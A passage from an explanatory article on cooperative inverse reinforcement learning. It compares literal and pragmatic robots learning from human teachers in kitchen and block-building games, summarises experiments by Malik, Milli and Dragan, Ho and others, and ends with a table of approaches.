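| Bread | 5/12 | 3/5 | 0.971 |
| Meat | 5/12 | 3/5 | 0.971 |
| Tomatoes | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |

After her action, the robot's remaining entropy averages 5/6 × 0.971 = 0.81 bits. It started at 1 bit, so her action gives the robot about 0.19 bits of information. The cooperative human adds tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Either action leaves the robot certain which meal she wants, so it gives the robot the full bit, about five times as much information.

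Malik and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulated kitchens with three ingredients and varying numbers of recipes. The CIRL pair always made the right dish, while the IRL pair failed up to half the time. These failures did not come from poor planning by the IRL robot, which computed the best response to the isolated human by solving the POMDP in which she is part of the environment.

Some of its failures may have had little to do with inference, because the comparison measures coordination as well as learning. In the two-dish kitchen, the robot starts with meat, and so does the isolated human five times in twelve. If they both add meat at the same step, they spoil both dishes, however much the robot has learned. A robot that always adds meat and then bread can help make either dish without learning anything, if the human works around its plan.

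The figure of 0.19 bits also depends on how the isolated human chooses between equally good ingredients. If she started every soup with tomatoes and every sandwich with bread, she would convey the full bit without meaning to, whereas starting everything with bread would convey nothing.

The robot in these games also has very little time to learn. In this kitchen, it learns slowly from watching the human act alone, but watching ten meals of the same dish, each started at random, would bring its error below 1%. Longer observation fails to distinguish two rewards only when they lead to the same behaviour.

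### Informative actions can be cheap

In the two-dish kitchen, the cooperative pair finishes either dish as fast as if both players had known which one the human wanted, so conveying the extra information takes no additional time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this "zero-cost pedagogy," and their fast algorithm relies on it.

The human can wait without losing reward only because the robot can make up for the lost step. A human cooking alone needs three steps to make a sandwich, for a reward of 0.857. Waiting first would raise that to four steps and lower the reward to 0.815. If she waited and the robot misunderstood the signal, she could lose the whole dish.

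There can also be too few actions to signal every goal, since one choice among four actions can't identify one of ten recipes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave the case in which one action suits several goals to future work. In other games, such as the paperclip example, signaling means giving up some reward from the start.

In an experiment by Ho and colleagues, participants who were showing someone a task earned as many points as those simply doing it (p = 0.80), but the task let them teach with almost no sacrifice. Participants lost no points by walking on a safe tile, so they could go back and forth over it to show that it was safe and lose only time. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much people would give up in order to teach, and the score leaves out the effort of working out what a learner will infer.

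### The robot has to interpret her correctly

A robot usually can't tell in advance whether a person is teaching. Malik and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong guess in a kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes. They paired four simulated humans with robots trained to expect each of them. "Noisy" here means Boltzmann-rational, and each number is the share of games in which the pair made the right dish.

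| Human's actual behaviour | Robot expects a rational teacher | Robot expects a noisy teacher | Robot expects a rational isolated human | Robot expects a noisy isolated human | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational teacher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Noisy teacher | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Rational, isolated | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Noisy, isolated | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

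The human's behaviour affects the success rate much more than the robot's model of it. A rational isolated human and a robot that expects one succeed 70% of the time. If the robot expects a rational teacher instead, but the human stays the same, this rises to 74%. Replacing the human with a rational teacher while the robot still expects an isolated human raises it from 70% to 100%, so the robot gains nothing more by expecting a teacher.

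Even the rise to 74% is probably due to chance, because by definition no robot can do better on average with a rational isolated human than a robot that plans exactly for such a human. Individual games vary so much that each figure would need about 800 games before a difference of this size could be distinguished from chance.

A teacher can succeed with a robot that doesn't expect to be taught, probably because she adapts to the robot she has. In the two-dish kitchen, she can add tomatoes if she wants soup and bread if she wants a sandwich. Bread raises a literal robot's belief that she wants a sandwich only to 3/5, but that is enough for the robot to start helping with one, and she can then finish it.

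The robot that expects a noisy isolated human does worst with teachers, probably because it treats their signals as possible mistakes. It does best with the human it was trained for, though it still makes the wrong dish more than half the time.

A larger follow-up added more kinds of noise and biased the human towards waiting by giving her an extra reward of 0.25 each time she waited. Teams still did much better when the human taught, even though such a bias might be expected to make waiting a less reliable signal.

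#### Why wrongly expecting a teacher is riskier

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is a worse mistake to take a teacher's behaviour at face value or to treat the behaviour of a human acting alone as a lesson. They define the players in a fixed order.

1. H₀ is the isolated human.
2. R₀ is the literal robot, the best response to H₀.
3. H₁ is the teaching human, who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does.
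4. R₁ is the pragmatic robot, the best response to H₁.

If U is the reward that a pair earns, then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

Each inequality follows from one of the definitions. R₁ is the best partner for H₁, so replacing it with R₀ can't help. With the literal robot R₀, H₁ does at least as well as H₀. R₀ is the best partner for H₀, so replacing it with R₁ can't help. A literal robot with a teacher therefore never does worse than a pragmatic robot with an isolated human. The proof covers every game in which the players share a reward, even if the human is not rational.

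But this proof assumes that the teacher does better than isolated behaviour when her partner is the literal robot. A human who has learned a different convention may not do better. In the kitchen, for example, a literal robot considers waiting impossible whichever dish she wants, so the result does not apply to a human who insists on waiting when she wants a sandwich.

A block-building game from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac illustrates the ranking. Two blocks are already in place, and the human adds one before the robot adds another. The human wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. An isolated human who wants the wide shape always builds at the side, while one who wants the tall shape chooses between the side and the top at random.

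Suppose the robot initially assigns a probability of 1/5 to the human wanting the wide shape. If she builds at the side, a literal robot raises that probability only to 1/3, so it builds on top and completes the tall shape. If she builds on top, it builds at the side, which also completes the tall shape, so she can't get the wide one either way. A pragmatic robot takes a block at the side to mean the wide shape and a block on top to mean the tall one. Neither paper gives the success rates below, but they follow from these rules if one person in five wants the wide shape.

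| Human | Robot | They build the right shape |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Pragmatic | 100% |
| Teaching | Literal | 80% |
| Isolated | Literal | 80% |
| Isolated | Pragmatic | 60% |

The pragmatic robot fails with isolated humans who want the tall shape and start at the side. On average, it is the better choice here only if more than half of people teach.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer Milli and Dragan by arguing that a pragmatic robot, however accurate its model is, responds more to what people do and so gives them more control over the result. The example supports this as well, since anyone who learns the code can get either shape from the pragmatic robot, while the literal robot always fails the person who wants the wide one. A designer has to decide whether average success matters more than ensuring that everyone can correct the robot.

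This control also depends on how reliable the robot thinks people are. In the block game, with the same starting belief and the paper's default setting for the robot's own noise, a block at the side raises the pragmatic robot's belief in the wide shape to 0.71 if the robot assumes β = 5. If it assumes β = 1, the belief rises only to 0.31, and the robot still builds the tall shape.

#### What happened with real demonstrations

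Milli and Dragan tested their ranking on demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people online. The participants moved around a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or lost them 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Half of the participants just did the task. The other half knew that someone would watch their path and then use what they had learned on a new grid. These participants also knew that they would receive a bonus based on that person's points.

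The literal robot interpreted each path as noisy but efficient behaviour. The pragmatic robot modelled the teacher as receiving a bonus for every step that raises the literal robot's belief in the true reward. Each robot then guessed which of the eight functions was correct.

As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were teaching, though this difference was not significant. In simulations with ideal teachers, the pragmatic robot had done clearly better.

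Part of the explanation is that not everyone asked to teach does so as the model predicts. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the people demonstrating the task, whereas the isolated model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people just doing it. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which only 70% taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

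A pragmatic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one, so real teachers must also differ from the model in other ways. Milli and Dragan think these unknown differences are the best reason to prefer a literal robot.

They tried a mixture of the two models, which predicted the teachers' actions far better than either model alone, but the pragmatic robot did no better when it used the mixture. They also show that a model can predict behaviour better and still lead to worse inferences about the reward. The following example is theirs, adapted to the kitchen.

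| Dish | What she did first | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup (3 meals) | Tomatoes twice, bread once | Tomatoes 2/3, bread 1/3 | Tomatoes 2/3, bread 1/3 |
| Sandwich (6 meals) | Bread twice, waited four times | Bread 1/3, wait 2/3 | Bread 2/3, wait 1/3 |

Only bread leaves any doubt. The accurate model puts the odds at even, and the inaccurate one favours the sandwich by 2 to 1. Two of the three meals that began with bread were sandwiches, so the inaccurate model gives the correct dishes a higher joint probability, 4/27 compared with 1/8. (The paper prints 8/81 for the inaccurate model, which would reverse the conclusion, but its own definitions give 4/27.)

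This example works because the robot starts with a prior of even odds, although two thirds of the meals were sandwiches, and the inaccurate model happens to compensate for that error. With the correct prior, the accurate model does better, 0.148 to 0.128. The warning still applies to models that are only approximately right. A model can be excellent at predicting habits unrelated to the reward, such as how quickly someone moves, and still be wrong about the actions that depend on the reward.

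Milli and Dragan conclude that designers should worry less about making robots pragmatic and more about making them easy to teach. This agrees with the four-recipe simulations, where the human's teaching produced almost all of the improvement.

### Whether people actually teach

Ho and colleagues found that people do teach when asked to. In their first experiment, 59 people moved to one of three goals on a grid, either for their own bonus or to show a partner where the reward was. For two of the goals, the researchers counted how often people took the route that best distinguished their goal from the others. People showing a partner took it on 1.82 of three attempts on average, compared with 1.05 for people just doing the task (p < 0.001).

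For the third goal, the model of teaching predicted no difference, but people who were showing swerved more often on the way (0.83 times on average, compared with 0.26). They may have been emphasising where they were heading. Unmodelled signals like this could mislead a robot that relies on a precise model of teaching.

The coloured-tile experiment, whose data Milli and Dragan used, found several more differences.

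| Behaviour | Showing | Doing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Share of steps on coloured tiles, after reaching the first one | 87% | 82% |
| Returns to a place already visited | 1.38 | 0.10 |

All three differences were significant (p < 0.01). A standard IRL algorithm also learned better from the people who were showing.

These participants believed they were teaching a person. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that this kind of demonstration depends on a shared understanding: the observer knows that the actor means to convey something. A person may not assume that a robot has this understanding, and the robot may not have it.

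#### The pilot study with a CIRL robot

Malik and colleagues ran a pilot in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots, one trained with CIRL and one with IRL. Each person played four games with each robot, one each with two, three, four and five possible recipes. The robot moved first, and the pair had two steps to finish the dish.

Across all the games, the CIRL robot succeeded more often, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The difference between the robots depended significantly on the number of recipes (p = 0.002). With five recipes the CIRL robot did significantly better, and with fewer there was no real difference. The human had only four actions, so with five recipes she could no longer give each one its own signal.

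Participants rated the CIRL robot higher on every scale, including trust and capability, and 10 of the 12 preferred it. So that people could adapt to each robot, the researchers had told them which was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer" that would only watch, but these labels may also have influenced the ratings. Ten of the 12 participants had a technical background, and each robot played only 12 games with five recipes. Malik and colleagues call the study "very preliminary," although they also describe its results as strong evidence for CIRL.

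Many participants said they behaved much the same way with both robots. One said she was "picking her ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible." If most of them did behave the same way with both, the pilot mainly compares how two robots interpret the same teaching. The CIRL robot's advantage with five recipes would then come from how it interprets the teaching, unlike most of the improvement in the simulations.

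#### Studies from 2025 and 2026

No larger comparison of a CIRL robot with an IRL robot seems to have followed the pilot. The Minecraft user study tested an assistant that had learned to work with a fixed model of people, but the study did not measure whether users were teaching. Other recent work studies how well people teach robots and what changes their teaching.

In *Training People to Reward Robots*, beginners received guidance based on machine teaching and learned to teach a movement skill with only eight demonstrations. The guidance improved the robot's learning in that experiment by 89% on the skill they had practised and by 70% on skills they had not seen during training. So untrained people can teach much less effectively than they could with some help, and a robot would be wrong to treat their demonstrations as those of an ideal teacher.

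Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) report in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* that people also adapt to what they think the robot is learning. They analysed 20 studies, chosen from the reference list of an earlier work rather than by a systematic search. In some of these studies, the robot was not learning but followed a script that made it look responsive, for example through its gaze. People still exaggerated their movements, changed their timing and modified their demonstrations.

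This supports the claim that people teach, but it creates a problem for the theory. In a CIRL game, the teaching human knows how the robot will update its belief. Dallas and colleagues point out that real teachers usually can't see this and have to guess from the robot's behaviour. A human might repeat a signal that the robot has already interpreted correctly, because the robot gave no sign of having understood.

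Two further experiments study whether the robot can guide its teacher. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), 26 participants gave ten demonstrations they thought would most help a robot arm, then ten more after the robot had guided them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) compares ways for a real robot arm to ask for demonstrations. In one, the robot first shows what it has learned so far, and in another it explains which features of the task it needs to learn about. The researchers then run standard IRL on the demonstrations and measure how good the resulting behaviour is. This is close to what Milli and Dragan recommend, since the robot keeps a simple learning method and helps the human teach it.

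### What each approach requires

The approaches differ in what they require of the human, how much computation they need and how much human behaviour they use. The entries in the last column have different units, so they can't be used to rank the approaches.

| Approach | Assumption about the human | Computation | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | She works as though she were alone | Inference, then planning for one agent | Ordinary demonstrations; 0.19 bits from the first action in the two-dish kitchen |
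| Standard IRL with a teacher | She knows how the robot learns, though it treats her as isolated | The same for the robot, but the teacher must plan her lessons | Often far fewer demonstrations, such as 17 examples for a grid of 81 cells |
| One round of best responses, by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac | She anticipates a literal robot, and every goal has its own free signal | Proportional to the number of goals times both players' numbers of actions, once the fully informed problem is solved | One action |
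| Exact CIRL, by Malik and colleagues | She follows her half of the joint plan, perhaps with a known level of noise | Exponential in the number of human actions | One action in the two-dish kitchen; no general bound |
| Best response to a learned model, as in Minecraft | She behaves like the people in the recordings | About 800 million simulated futures in training | 18 recorded episodes, plus each new user's actions |
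| Repeated play, by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues | She follows a set learning algorithm, and her preferences do not react to the players | Polynomial, for about 63% of the best reward | Regret grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, or √T with a shared code |
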